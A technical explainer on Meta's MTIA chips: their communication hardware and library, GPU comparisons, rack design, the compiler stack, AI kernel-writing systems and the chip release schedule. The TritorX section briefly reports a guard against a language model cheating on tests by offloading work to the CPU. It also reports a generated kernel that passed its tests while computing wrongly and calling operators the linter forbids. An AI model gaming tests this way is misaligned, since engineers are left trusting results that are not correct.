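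The adding units let the chip run an AllReduce, which sums data from many chips, without using the processing elements. Each unit can add two blocks of numbers in memory and write the result over one of them or to a third location. It handles 128 bytes per clock cycle from each input, or 96 if all sixteen units are busy. Together the units reach 2.8 TB/s, more than twice what the network can deliver, so the additions don't hold up the incoming data.

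The units accept numbers in BF16, FP16 and the 32-bit format FP32. They always add in FP32 and then convert the result back to the original format. If the data is in BF16, each chip along the way rounds the running sum again. Sending FP32 avoids this but doubles the traffic. Meta says one benefit of the chip's high network bandwidth is the ability to use more precise formats.

### One AllReduce on four chips

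Meta's communication library for MTIA is the Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL). When a PyTorch program calls a collective operation, HCCL compiles the whole operation into a set of subgraphs on the host processor before any data moves. Each subgraph lists sends, receives, additions and copies, along with the conditions under which each may start. The host copies the subgraphs into the chip's HBM and is not involved after that. The chip's control core checks that it is the collective's turn, then passes each subgraph to a message engine.

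Bland and colleagues illustrate this with a ring AllReduce on four chips. Suppose chips A, B, C and D have each computed 400 MB of gradients for the same dense layers, and each needs the sum of all four sets. HCCL divides the gradients into four pieces of 100 MB. Each chip sends only to the next chip in the ring, and D sends to A. In the table, "1: A+B" means piece 1, summed over chips A and B.

| Step | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A |
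|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: D |
| 2 | 4: D+A | 1: A+B | 2: B+C | 3: C+D |
| 3 | 3: C+D+A | 4: D+A+B | 1: A+B+C | 2: B+C+D |
| 4 | 2: total | 3: total | 4: total | 1: total |
| 5 | 1: total | 2: total | 3: total | 4: total |
| 6 | 4: total | 1: total | 2: total | 3: total |

In each of the first three steps, every chip receives a piece and adds its own numbers to it. By the end of the third step, each chip has the complete total for one piece. In the last three steps, the chips only pass these totals around.

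Chip B's message engine might work through a list like this:

1. Prepare to receive piece 1 from A, and send piece 2 to C.
2. Wait for piece 1 to arrive, then have the adding unit add B's own piece 1 to it.
3. Send the sum to C, and prepare to receive piece 4 from A.
4. Do the same for piece 4. When piece 3 arrives, add B's numbers to complete its total.
5. Send the total for piece 3 to C, then forward the totals for pieces 2 and 1 as they arrive from A. Keep the total for piece 4, which arrives last.

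Some of the conditions in the list protect the data. For example, the engine must not send a sum before the addition has finished, or reuse a buffer while the network interface is still reading from it.

Each chip sends 600 MB in total, which takes 0.75 milliseconds at 800 GB/s. If chip A instead collected all the gradients, added them up and sent the totals back, it would receive 1,200 MB and then send 1,200 MB, which would take four times as long. In practice, HCCL often splits the data across several rings because a single message engine can't keep all the interfaces busy.

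A transfer can also arrive before the receiving chip has prepared for it. The receiver then rejects it, and the sender waits a little longer before each retry. HCCL avoids this by having the receiver signal that it is ready before the first send. After that, the algorithm itself ensures that enough receives are waiting.

The processing elements take no part in this. In the backward pass, the gradients for the model's last layers are ready first, so the message engines can add them up while the processing elements work on earlier layers. By then, the host is usually compiling a later collective. In the training jobs that Bland and colleagues examined, compilation never delayed the chips.

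### Why communication slows a GPU's calculations

Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, normally runs collectives on the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which also do the model's calculations. The SMs copy the data into a temporary buffer on the sending GPU and out of another on the receiving GPU, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's own GPU software. The copying also uses HBM bandwidth. Nvidia says a ring collective can occupy 16 or more SMs, and 16 is about 11% of the 148 on a B200.

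How much communication slows a chip's other work depends heavily on the software. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) timed matrix multiplications on B200 GPUs during an AllGather, in which every chip collects data from all the others. The multiplications took a median of 32.9% longer with standard NCCL, but only 3.9% longer when the GPU's copy engines, which are separate hardware for moving data, handled the AllGather.

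Copy engines cannot add, so Nvidia offers this mode only for collectives that just move data, such as AllToAll and AllGather. It also works only among GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up connection, so traffic between servers still needs another method (*HOCCL*, 2026).

*The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) tested several methods on a ReduceScatter, a collective that adds data and corresponds to the first three steps of the ring above. Standard NCCL finished in 6.75 milliseconds but slowed a matrix multiplication by 69%. Limiting NCCL to a few SMs cut the slowdown to 2.7%, but the ReduceScatter took 26.35 milliseconds. A new method, TIDE, which uses SMs mainly for the additions, took 6.96 milliseconds and slowed the multiplication by 2.9%.

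Meta reports that running collectives slows computation on MTIA 300 by less than 0.5%, compared with "over 20%" on unnamed "traditional GPUs". Bland and colleagues measured the MTIA 300 slowdown on 16 chips in one rack. Each chip ran a large matrix multiplication while the message engines carried out 100 collectives in a row, and the test was repeated with several kinds of collective and amounts of data. The multiplication slowed by at most about 1 TFLOPS.

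Meta's description of GPUs in its comparison is fair for standard NCCL but out of date for the best GPU software, which has reduced the slowdown to a few percent. MTIA 300 still has an advantage because its engines also handle additions and traffic between racks.

Matrix multiplication is also a favourable test for MTIA 300 because it reuses each number many times, so it needs relatively little HBM bandwidth. If 1 TFLOPS was 0.5% of the speed, the multiplication ran at about 200 TFLOPS, a third of the chip's BF16 peak. Embedding lookups depend much more on HBM. Communication at 0.94 TB/s in each direction at once could use nearly a third of the chip's 6.1 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, unless the cache handles some of the traffic.

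*The Endgame of FSDP Communication* reports that heavy traffic from seven other GPUs slowed a memory-bound program by up to 47% when SMs moved the data and by up to 44% when copy engines did. This suggests that separate communication hardware does little for programs that are already waiting for memory. Meta has not published such a test for MTIA 300.

### 940 GB/s within a rack

To measure communication speed, Bland and colleagues ran each collective operation 1,000 times after 100 warm-up runs. They excluded most of the scheduling time, which would normally overlap with other work. Within one rack of 16 chips, HCCL reached up to 940 GB/s per chip, or 94% of the 1 TB/s available.

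This result helps explain why Meta's sources seem to disagree about the bandwidth inside the rack. Bland and colleagues assign eight interfaces to scale-up and two to scale-out, which gives 800 GB/s and 200 GB/s. Krishnamurthy and Bland give "up to" 1 TB/s for scale-up and 200 GB/s for scale-out.

Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, support the first division. They report that a switch called Tahan provides each MTIA 300 with 6.4 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth, which is exactly eight interfaces. (One Tahan switch handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for eight chips, so a rack of 16 needs at least two.)

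But eight interfaces cannot carry 940 GB/s. The two scale-out interfaces presumably carried some of the traffic between chips in the same rack. The 1 TB/s would then be the total for all ten active interfaces, including the 200 GB/s, when no data has to leave the rack. Bland and colleagues also seem to count this way when they put the scale-up bandwidth of MTIA 300 at 2.2 times that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 has 450 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, and 2.2 times that is about 1 TB/s.

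Once a job needs more than one rack, its speed depends on the kind of collective. In an AllGather on 128 chips, each chip starts with one piece of data and ends up with all 128. The chips fill eight racks of 16, so each rack needs 112 pieces from outside, and each of those has to enter the rack only once. Each chip can therefore fetch seven pieces over the slower links between racks and receive the other 120 it needs over the rack's fast internal network. If the two transfers overlap perfectly, the limit is about 847 GB/s. Bland and colleagues measured 838 GB/s.

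The links between racks limit AllToAll more, because every chip sends different data to every other chip. With 32 chips in two racks, about half of each chip's data has to cross between racks at 200 GB/s, which limits the total to about 390 GB/s. Recommendation models spend most of their communication time on AllToAll, so the 940 GB/s figure is a poor guide to large training jobs.

### Comparisons with GPUs

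Meta has published several other comparisons, but it names the GPU in only some of them.

| Result for MTIA 300 | Setup | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Total communication time 3.9 times as fast | Production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 accelerators | "Equivalent GPU cluster", type not named |
| Forward and backward passes over 1.8 times as fast | Training of recommendation models, shown at Hot Chips in August 2026 | Not named |
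| Overall performance about equal, at a competitive total cost of ownership | Same talk | Not named |
| Collectives notably faster | 16 or more accelerators, or messages over 16 MB | H100 with NCCL |
| Collectives tend to be slower | Small messages | H100 with NCCL |

The 3.9-fold figure covers communication only, and Meta didn't say how much of each training step communication took up in this model. If GPUs spent 30% of each step waiting for communication, making all communication 3.9 times as fast would shorten the step by 22%. The gain would be smaller if software already ran most of the communication at the same time as calculations, as Meta says it does for its large advertising model GEM.

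If Meta's baseline was a cluster of typical H100 servers, most of the gain could come simply from MTIA 300 having more network hardware. Each GPU in such a server has one network interface of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, for traffic to other servers. MTIA 300 has 200 GB/s, four times as much.

The 1.8-fold speedup would also make sense if the baseline were an H100. MTIA 300 has 1.8 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and ServeTheHome reported that Meta's presenters credited the speedup partly to memory and cache bandwidth. The two figures could match by coincidence, though.

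The claim that MTIA 300 only equals GPUs overall is hard to reconcile with the claims that its communication and its forward and backward passes are faster. The results may come from different models, or the parity claim may refer to a newer GPU than the other two claims do. Without the baselines, the parity claim is the safest one to use for whole training jobs, and it implies that any advantage of MTIA 300 must come from its cost.

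### Small messages

MTIA 300's disadvantage with small messages comes partly from the steps before a transfer. Bland and colleagues measured 2.9 microseconds for the control core to dispatch a job and 1.1 microseconds for a message engine to carry out a minimal one. An interface can send 4 KB in 0.04 microseconds, so nearly all the time for a message of that size passes before the chip starts sending it. A 16 MB message takes 20 microseconds to send even at 800 GB/s, so the delay matters much less.

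Language models send many small messages when they generate text, so Meta has developed faster methods for such traffic on MTIA 300.

For mixture-of-experts models, HCCL normally cannot compile an AllToAll until the router has decided how many tokens go to each expert. Meta instead compiles and schedules the AllToAll early. The router's program then writes the missing sizes directly into the chip's memory and changes another value there to signal that the exchange can begin. In one recorded example, the AllToAll was active for 123 microseconds, but the calculations had to wait for only 31 of them.

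The processing elements can also write to the express doorbells without going through the control core or a message engine. This adds about 0.45 microseconds to each transfer compared with using a message engine, but it avoids the overhead of scheduling a separate job. An AllReduce or AllToAll within the rack took less than six microseconds this way. Most of that time is the network round trip, so better software could reduce it only slightly. So for the smallest messages, Meta goes back to running communication on the compute units, much as NCCL does on a GPU.

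A delay of six microseconds per AllReduce would still limit how fast a language model generates text. In the earlier example, eight MTIA 450 chips could read a 60-layer model's 20 GB of weights in 0.14 milliseconds. Splitting such a model in the usual way requires two AllReduces per layer, or 120 per token. At six microseconds each, these would take 0.72 milliseconds, five times as long as reading the weights. Eight chips could therefore generate at most about 1,170 tokens per second for one user, compared with 920 on a single chip. MTIA 450 may well communicate faster than MTIA 300, but Meta has not published its latency.

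### The 72-chip rack

With MTIA 400, Meta enlarged the scale-up group from 16 chips to 72. Each tray holds four chips, so a full rack has 18 trays. The trays plug into a backplane that connects every chip to a set of Ethernet switches.

The switches let any chip use its full 1.2 TB/s to communicate with any other. If Meta instead wired all 72 chips directly to one another, each connection would get only about 17 GB/s. That would suit mixture-of-experts models poorly, because one expert may suddenly receive far more tokens than the rest.

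Sunkad and Baldonado previewed a rack design with 72 accelerators and switch chips that each handle 102.4 terabits per second. Together, 72 MTIA 400 chips have about 690 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth, so connecting them at full speed would take at least seven of these switch chips.

MTIA 400 has 1.2 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth, equal to the combined bandwidth of all twelve interfaces on MTIA 300. Its scale-out traffic goes separately through a PCIe switch at 100 GB/s per chip, half the scale-out bandwidth of MTIA 300. Meta attributes MTIA 300's higher scale-out bandwidth to that chip's small scale-up group and its focus on recommendation models.

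The effect of this trade-off depends on job size. The table shows the highest possible AllToAll speed per chip if every chip sends the same amount of data to every other chip and the job uses as few racks as possible.

| Chips in the job | MTIA 300: share of data leaving the rack | MTIA 300: limit (GB/s) | MTIA 400: share of data leaving the rack | MTIA 400: limit (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 1,000 | 0% | 1,200 |
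| 64 | 76% | 260 | 0% | 1,200 |
| 144 | 90% | 220 | 50% | 200 |
| 288 | 95% | 210 | 75% | 130 |

MTIA 400 could therefore run an AllToAll on 64 chips more than four times as fast as MTIA 300. That many chips can hold a very large language model, with its experts spread across them. For jobs with hundreds of chips, such as one of the recommendation training jobs Bland and colleagues recorded, MTIA 300 would have the higher limit.

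Meta uses Ethernet for both scale-up and scale-out. In *Co-Designing MTIA's Communication Stack*, Patil says Meta chose Ethernet over a proprietary connection because it is mature and open. Nvidia's NVLink is the best-known alternative for scale-up. Ethernet was not originally meant for the tightly connected groups of chips in scale-up, so Meta and other companies launched the Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) initiative, which Meta introduced in *OCP Summit 2025* (2025). Sunkad and Baldonado say that Meta is moving towards an ESUN-based design for future MTIA chips.

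### Cooling the rack

The accelerators in an MTIA 400 rack give off 86 kilowatts of heat. Removing that heat with air that warms up by 10 °C would take about seven cubic metres of air per second, compared with about two litres of water per second for the same temperature rise.

In older data centres, Meta puts the radiators and fans of its air-assisted liquid cooling system in racks next to the MTIA rack. The heat still ends up in the room, so the building's air conditioning must be able to remove it. The extra racks also take up floor space that could hold servers. In data centres with a central liquid supply, MTIA 400 can use that instead.

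### Larger groups for MTIA 500

In Meta's March specifications, MTIA 500 has the same 72-chip group as MTIA 400 and MTIA 450. According to ServeTheHome, however, Meta's presenters said at Hot Chips in August that MTIA 500 would emphasize scaling more, in line with an industry trend towards groups of more than 72 chips. They did not give a new group size.

Meta's Dan Rabinovitsj had said earlier that the company would need a rack for up to 256 accelerators by the third quarter of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. That date would fit MTIA 500, but the article did not name a chip, and Meta also buys accelerators from other companies.

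Meta plans to use the same rack for all three chips, so a scale-up group of 256 would probably have to span several racks. At 1,700 watts each, 256 MTIA 500 chips would have a combined thermal design power of 435 kilowatts, about five times that of the accelerators in an MTIA 400 rack.

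## How existing models are made to run on the chips

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch and run them on GPUs first. A PyTorch model is a series of operators, such as "multiply these matrices" or "sort these numbers". Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on one kind of chip. GPU makers supply kernels for the common operators, but Meta has to provide its own for MTIA. PyTorch's built-in library alone has more than 540 operators, according to Zhu and colleagues.

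Meta's own models add many more. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu et al., 2026) counts over 200 operators that only prepare data for ad-ranking models, such as by putting a number into a range or converting an ID into a row number for an embedding table. These operators involve little arithmetic, but if MTIA lacks a kernel for even one, Meta can't run the whole model on the chip. It has to prepare the data on separate CPU servers or postpone the launch until someone writes the kernel.

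Preparing data on separate servers adds delay. For one production model on MTIA, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds when the machine sending the request prepared the data itself. With a separate group of CPU servers in between, this time rose to 97 milliseconds, close to the 100-millisecond limit for ad ranking. Liao and colleagues attribute 10 to 20 milliseconds to the extra network traffic.

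An expert needs an estimated two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, writing kernels for the 200 data-preparation operators would take one engineer between 8 and 31 years, and the engineer would have to redo much of the work for the next chip.

### From PyTorch to the processing elements

Suppose a model adds two arrays and squares the result. In eager mode, PyTorch launches a ready-made kernel for each operator as the program reaches it. The addition reads two arrays from memory and writes one. The squaring then reads that array and writes another, for a total of five array transfers.

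In graph mode, PyTorch analyses the program before running it:

1. A developer calls `torch.compile`, and PyTorch records the operators and the data that passes between them as a graph.
2. TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, looks for operators it can merge. Here it generates a single kernel, written in Triton, that reads the two arrays, adds and squares the numbers, and writes the result. Only three arrays move.
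3. Meta's Triton compiler assigns each step to a part of the processing element, such as the unit that copies data or the one that does simple arithmetic. Meta built this compiler on MLIR, an open-source toolkit for translating programs in many small stages.
4. The compiler then reserves local memory for the data and works out when each unit may read or overwrite it.
5. Finally, it passes the program to Clang, which belongs to the open-source compiler project LLVM. Clang produces the instructions for the element's RISC-V cores.

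The compiler can also produce readable C++ before its last step. Meta's kernel experts use this code to find mistakes, and they can edit and test it without going back to Triton.

When the model runs, software called the runtime manages the chip's memory, schedules the kernels and coordinates several chips. The chips communicate through Meta's HCCL library, which Bland and colleagues connected to both of PyTorch's interfaces for distributed computing, the established c10d and the newer torchcomms.

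The driver, the layer below the runtime, controls the chip from the host server. Meta runs it as an ordinary program rather than inside the core of the operating system, where drivers usually run and a fault can crash the whole server. Meta wrote both the driver and the chip's firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

For language models, Meta uses a plug-in for vLLM that replaces important operators with MTIA kernels, including FlashAttention and a merged version of LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer. The plug-in also compiles the model in graph mode with MTIA's own compiler. Developers keep vLLM's other features, such as continuous batching, which lets new requests join a batch as soon as earlier ones finish. Meta's March post gives no speed figures for the plug-in.

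### Where GPU programs do not fit

Triton matters to MTIA because Meta already has over 8,000 kernels written in it, more than in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, according to Liao and colleagues. But Triton's designers had GPUs in mind, and its existing compiler relies on GPU hardware to manage caches and run other work during waits. On MTIA 200, software has to do much of this, so Zhu and colleagues wrote a new compiler.

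Memory access was one of the main difficulties. MTIA's copying unit is fast but only handles regular patterns, such as every row of a rectangular block. Triton programmers often calculate a separate address for every number, even when the addresses form a regular pattern. The compiler tries to recognise the pattern from the calculation. If it fails, the small RISC-V cores have to fetch the numbers instead, which is much slower.

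Dividing the work is harder too. A Triton kernel can split its job into any number of pieces, but MTIA 200 has 64 processing elements to run them on. In attention, later pieces usually take longer because their tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to. Suppose two elements share eight pieces that take 1 to 8 units of time, in order. Giving the first four pieces to one element and the last four to the other makes them work for 10 and 26 units. A zigzag order gives pieces 1, 4, 5 and 8 to one element and 2, 3, 6 and 7 to the other, so both finish after 18. Zhu and colleagues measured speedups of up to 80% from this change in a production workload. In this simple model, the maximum speedup with 64 elements is about 98%.

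Meta also added commands to Triton for features that GPUs lack. One command identifies the processing element a kernel is running on, which helps when neighbouring elements share data. Another uses the dedicated network that adds up partial results from several elements. A third keeps a large block of data in local memory and takes slices from it repeatedly. On a GPU, the cache would often do this automatically. Programmers can also specify which of an element's two cores should handle an operation.

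These extensions are optional, and ordinary Triton code still works without them. But Meta's fastest matrix multiplication kernels use them.

Before settling on Triton, Meta developed its own language for MTIA, called KNYFE. Kernels written in KNYFE were as fast as expert C++ code for matrix multiplication and less common operators, but only the most experienced programmers could cope with the unfamiliar syntax, so Meta abandoned the language.

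### What Triton achieved on MTIA 200

With the extensions, Triton kernels for matrix multiplication consistently reached more than 80% of the chip's theoretical limit, about the same as C++ kernels that experts had tuned by hand. Zhu and colleagues also tested 17 less common kernels from production models and found that most performed about as well as the C++ versions.

To measure operator coverage, Meta collected the operators that ten of its internal models use, with the exact data types and array sizes, and ran each combination through TorchInductor and Triton. About 94.5% passed for inference and 94.7% for training. Hardware limitations caused most of the failures.

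By the second quarter of 2025, Meta was using Triton kernels in about 60 types of production model on MTIA, three times as many as in the previous quarter. The kernels accounted for half of these models' layers and 47% of the running time outside matrix multiplication. These figures come from a paper Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026, but its production data stop in mid-2025, so Triton's share may be quite different now.

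Merging operators automatically produced a smaller gain for a whole model. When Meta trained a recommendation model on MTIA, the kernels TorchInductor generated were 31% faster overall than the handwritten ones they replaced, but the complete model processed only 4% more queries per second, partly because these kernels took up a small share of the running time. Zhu and colleagues do not name the chip generation used for this test, but it may have been MTIA 300, since Meta designed MTIA 200 for inference.

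Their test of portability is more relevant to existing models. Meta took 16 Triton kernels written for GPUs and tried to use them on MTIA 200. Eleven ran without being redesigned and were fast enough for their purpose. The other five needed changes:

| Kernels | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Address calculations too irregular for the copying unit | Small, and still works on GPUs |
| 1 | Results differed too much when number formats were mixed | Small, with explicit conversions |
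| 2 | Compiler could not make a complex kernel fast enough | Rewritten around MTIA's memory and processing elements |

Some of the 16 kernels also had hidden errors. When a block of data extends past the end of an array, a Triton program can mask the missing positions. Certain GPUs happen to fill these with zeros, and the programmers had relied on that instead of specifying zeros. MTIA left whatever was in memory, which produced wrong results and sometimes invalid addresses. The corrected kernels worked on both GPUs and MTIA.

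### TritorX: an AI system that aims for coverage

Even with Triton, somebody has to write hundreds of kernels. Meta has built an AI system, TritorX, to produce correct kernels for as many operators as possible, even if the kernels are slow. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

TritorX gives a language model PyTorch's description of an operator and three example kernels. The language model writes a kernel and a wrapper, which is Python code that prepares the inputs and launches the kernel. A linter checks the code for forbidden commands. TritorX then compiles the kernel, runs it on a real MTIA chip and compares the results with those from a CPU. If something fails, the language model receives the error message, the differing numbers or a crash report, and tries again. It gets up to 15 tries per session and up to three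 sessions per operator.

The linter is also meant to stop a language model from cheating on the tests by sending the data to the CPU or calling an existing PyTorch operator.

Hammond and colleagues ran TritorX on 568 operators, after excluding some that MTIA does not support or that are hard to test, such as those using complex or random numbers. For 481 of them (84.7%), it produced kernels that passed all their tests, more than 20,000 in total. That result combines many runs with different settings. A single run with the standard settings covered 72% of the operators when TritorX used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 55% when it used Meta's Code World Model (CWM). Using 200 MTIA chips, TritorX completed 95% of a run in two hours.

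Hammond and colleagues also tried to use TritorX to generate every kernel needed to train four models: a small language model, a standard recommendation model and two of Meta's internal ones. It covered between 80% and 87% of each model's operators, so engineers would still have had to supply the rest to run the whole model.

Kernels that pass the tests can still contain errors. One kernel published by Hammond and colleagues calculates binary cross-entropy, a common measure of error for models that predict clicks. If a model gives a click a probability of zero and the person clicks anyway, PyTorch caps the error at 100. The generated kernel adds a tiny number to the probability before taking the logarithm, so it returns about 18.4. Its wrapper also calls PyTorch's sum and mean operators, although the linter is supposed to stop wrappers from using other operators for calculations.

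### KernelEvolve: a search for faster kernels

KernelEvolve, which Meta uses in production, optimizes kernels for speed as well as correctness. It works with several language models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and CWM. It tests each candidate kernel on the target chip and scores it by its speed relative to PyTorch's compiled version. A kernel that fails or gives wrong results scores zero. Promising candidates become starting points for new ones, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The next prompt includes measurements of where a kernel loses time, so the language model can try to fix that problem.

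MTIA is especially difficult for language models because its manuals and code are almost entirely absent from public training data. Liao and colleagues report that, without extra help, the models write Triton as if for a GPU, and the resulting code fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong answers. KernelEvolve therefore searches a collection of Meta's internal documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

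Hammond and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion with TritorX. They got the best results from simple prompts without MTIA documentation, and relied on error messages to teach the language model the chip's rules. The difference may lie in how much text the language model is given. Their early attempts put extensive specifications in the opening prompt, whereas KernelEvolve selects documents for the current problem.

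Liao and colleagues tested KernelEvolve on 160 PyTorch operators for Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and "MTIA v3", which is probably MTIA 300, since Bland and colleagues call that chip the third generation. All 480 combinations of operator and chip gave correct results. This does not show that KernelEvolve is more reliable than TritorX, because these operators were relatively simple, while TritorX attempted most of PyTorch's test suite.

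The speed results are harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues compared KernelEvolve's kernels with PyTorch for two data-preparation tasks. MapId converts known IDs into consecutive numbers, and MBDT sorts values into numbered ranges.

| Task | Chip | PyTorch operators without an MTIA kernel | Speed compared with PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapId | MTIA 200 | 5 | 0.78 to 4.07 times |
| MapId | MTIA v3 | 3 | 0.80 to 1.36 times |
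| MBDT | MTIA 200 | 2 | 2.94 to 9.25 times |
| MBDT | MTIA v3 | 1 | 2.31 to 3.09 times |

Much of the speedup on MTIA 200 comes from a slow baseline. PyTorch had to send operators without a kernel to the host's CPU and wait for the results, while KernelEvolve's version ran entirely on the chip. MTIA v3 supports more of the operators, so there was less to gain. In one MapId test with 10,000 known IDs and a batch of 10,000, PyTorch took 1.69 milliseconds on MTIA 200 and KernelEvolve's kernel took 0.52. Switching to MTIA v3 reduced the time far more than the new kernel had, to 0.063 milliseconds with PyTorch.

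KernelEvolve also sped up a convolution, an operation that looks for patterns in a sequence of user actions. Its version was 6.5 times as fast as PyTorch's on MTIA v3, but only 2.3 times as fast on an H100. Nvidia's software was already better, so here too the figures do not show that MTIA v3 is faster than an H100. The largest speedup Liao and colleagues report on MTIA is 17-fold, for the backward pass of a normalisation layer.

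Some generated kernels were slower than PyTorch's, as the lower ends of the MapId ranges show. In production, Meta's software checks the input size and uses PyTorch's version when that is faster.

The best evidence of practical value is faster training of a complete model. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an April blog post about the same system, reported that the system's kernels had raised an ads model's training throughput on MTIA by more than 25%. The post does not name the chip, but it was presumably MTIA 300, which was already training recommendation models in production.

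### Does a model need rewriting for MTIA?

Meta said in its March announcement of the new chips that "no MTIA-specific rewrites are required to enable models." This is plausible for ordinary PyTorch code. A developer can use the same `torch.compile` command as on a GPU, and Meta says it runs production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time.

But the claim holds only if MTIA has all the necessary kernels. Liao and colleagues write that when a kernel is missing, Meta must either rewrite the model or run part of it on a CPU, and that neither is acceptable given the time limits in production. Their list of missing operators includes some for MTIA v3, so the problem did not end with MTIA 200.

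Models that come with their own GPU kernels are more likely to need changes, as five of Zhu and colleagues' 16 kernels did. MTIA also has rules that a GPU programmer might not expect. For example, memory accesses have to start at multiples of 32 bytes. A row of 100 BF16 numbers takes up 200 bytes, so if the rows are stored back to back, the second one doesn't start at a multiple of 32. Padding each row to 112 numbers, or 224 bytes, solves this. The compiler also rejects kernels that write to scattered addresses unless the programmer explicitly allows such writes.

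Getting a model to run is also easier than making it run efficiently, as Meta's eight months of work on one advertising model for MTIA 200 showed. Meta's statement is therefore fair for a developer whose model uses supported operators and does not have to be especially efficient. Demanding models still require a lot of MTIA-specific work from kernel engineers and AI systems, and sometimes changes to the model itself.

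### What is known about the newer chips

Most of the detailed software results come from MTIA 200. Bland and colleagues' communication tests cover MTIA 300, and KernelEvolve's results for MTIA v3 probably do too. None of these papers reports kernel speeds for MTIA 400, 450 or 500.

Meta says its software offers developers a consistent experience across all generations, but it said in its April post that a kernel tuned for one generation will underperform on the next because memory, number formats and computing units change. Developers may therefore be able to keep their PyTorch code while Meta retunes many of the underlying kernels.

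Meta can start part of this work before a chip exists. Hammond and colleagues ran TritorX on a simulator of an unnamed future MTIA chip and covered 73.1% of the operators in a single run with GPT-OSS, about the same as the 72% from a single run on real chips. They passed the failures to the compiler and chip engineers, who could look for problems before the design went to the factory. Meta can use such a simulator to check whether a kernel gives the right answer, but it needs the finished chip to measure the kernel's speed.

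## How a new chip every six months is meant to work, and how far it has gone

Meta designs each chip for the models it expects to run about two years later, and that forecast can be wrong. By the time MTIA 300, a chip for recommendation models, was in production, demand for generative AI had surged. In response, Meta plans to make smaller changes more often, releasing a new chip roughly every six months that revises the previous one.

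### Overlapping projects

To release a chip every six months, Meta develops several at once. In the simplified schedule below, each chip takes two years to develop, and Meta starts a new one every six months.

| Month | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Chip D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forecast | – | – | – |
| 6 | Design | Forecast | – | – |
| 12 | First samples | Design | Forecast | – |
| 18 | Testing | First samples | Design | Forecast |
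| 24 | In data centres | Testing | First samples | Design |
| 30 | In data centres | In data centres | Testing | First samples |

From month 24, a new chip arrives every six months. In return, Meta always has about four unfinished projects to pay for and staff.

Releasing two chips a year instead of one reduces the average age of the forecast behind the newest chip by only three months. Chip A's forecast is 24 months old when the chip arrives and 30 months old when chip B replaces it as the newest, so its average age over that period is 27 months. With one new chip a year, the average would be 30 months, and with one every two years it would be 36.

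A larger gain requires shortening some of the work. Meta says it can make improvements "in months rather than years" because it can upgrade each chiplet separately. For example, if its engineers could still add a number format to the compute chiplet a year before deployment, that feature would be based on a one-year-old forecast, even if the plan for the rest of the package was two years old.

Meta's real projects overlap in much the same way. In mid-September 2026, MTIA 400 was due to enter production, engineers were testing the first samples of MTIA 450, and the design of MTIA 500 was about a month from completion, according to 杨. Meta expects MTIA 500 to reach its data centres by the end of 2027, about 14 months after the design is finished. If manufacturing, testing and installation take that long, Meta can keep to a six-month schedule only by starting each chip well before the previous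 one is in use.

### What Meta reuses

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share one chassis, rack and network design. Most of the changes are inside the package.

| Part | From MTIA 400 to 450 | From MTIA 450 to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis, rack and network | Same | Same |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip | Same | Same |
| Compute | 75% more in MX4, new hardware for attention | 43% more in MX4, four smaller chiplets |
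| Memory | Twice the bandwidth, same capacity | 50% more bandwidth, up to 78% more capacity |
| Thermal design power | 1,200 to 1,400 W | 1,400 to 1,700 W |

Because the network speeds are unchanged, Meta could use the same network chiplets in all three products, though its March post does not list which chiplets carry over. The compute chiplets have to change each time.

Sharing a rack also saves work because each new rack design needs its own power supply, cooling, cabling and switches, which engineers have to test together before installing thousands of racks. Meta has found this sort of work slow with other companies' hardware. In an internal memo that Reuters saw in July, Meta wrote that adopting the latest GPUs at its scale "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time."

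MTIA 300 works in groups of 16 and doesn't use this shared design, so MTIA 400 needed a new rack, a new backplane and liquid cooling as well as a new chip. MTIA 450 and 500 should only have to fit into that existing system. If the approach works, the step from MTIA 300 to MTIA 400 should be the slowest of the series.

TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet on modular chiplets, disciplined growth in power and stable workloads. Power is a constraint because a rack of MTIA 500 chips needs about 42% more power and cooling than a rack of MTIA 400 chips. The need for stable workloads is more awkward, because Meta justifies its fast schedule by saying that workloads change quickly. A shared rack makes it easy to respond to some changes, such as a new number format, but harder to respond to others. If models soon need groups of several hundred chips, for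 example, a design built around groups of 72 will be a handicap.

### What the speed costs

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million, so frequent releases raise the design cost per chip by spreading each design over fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a design costs $400 million and Meta installs 800,000 chips a year. A new design every two years would add $250 to the cost of each chip, while one every six months would add $1,000. If reuse halved the cost of each design, the six-month schedule would add $500, still twice as much as the slower one.

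Meta argues that modular designs keep the development effort small and that the benefits of well-optimised chips "can offset" it. That is plausible for a company buying so many accelerators, because saving a few thousand dollars per chip would easily cover the extra $750 in this example. But Meta gave no development costs in March, so outsiders can't check whether the benefits offset them.

Each generation also needs its own software work. Meta's engineers spent eight months on one advertising model for MTIA 200, longer than the planned six months between chips. By the end of 2027, Meta could have five generations in service, from MTIA 200 to MTIA 500, with very different memory and networks. AI systems that write kernels, such as KernelEvolve, are therefore important to the schedule as well as to the speed of the chips.

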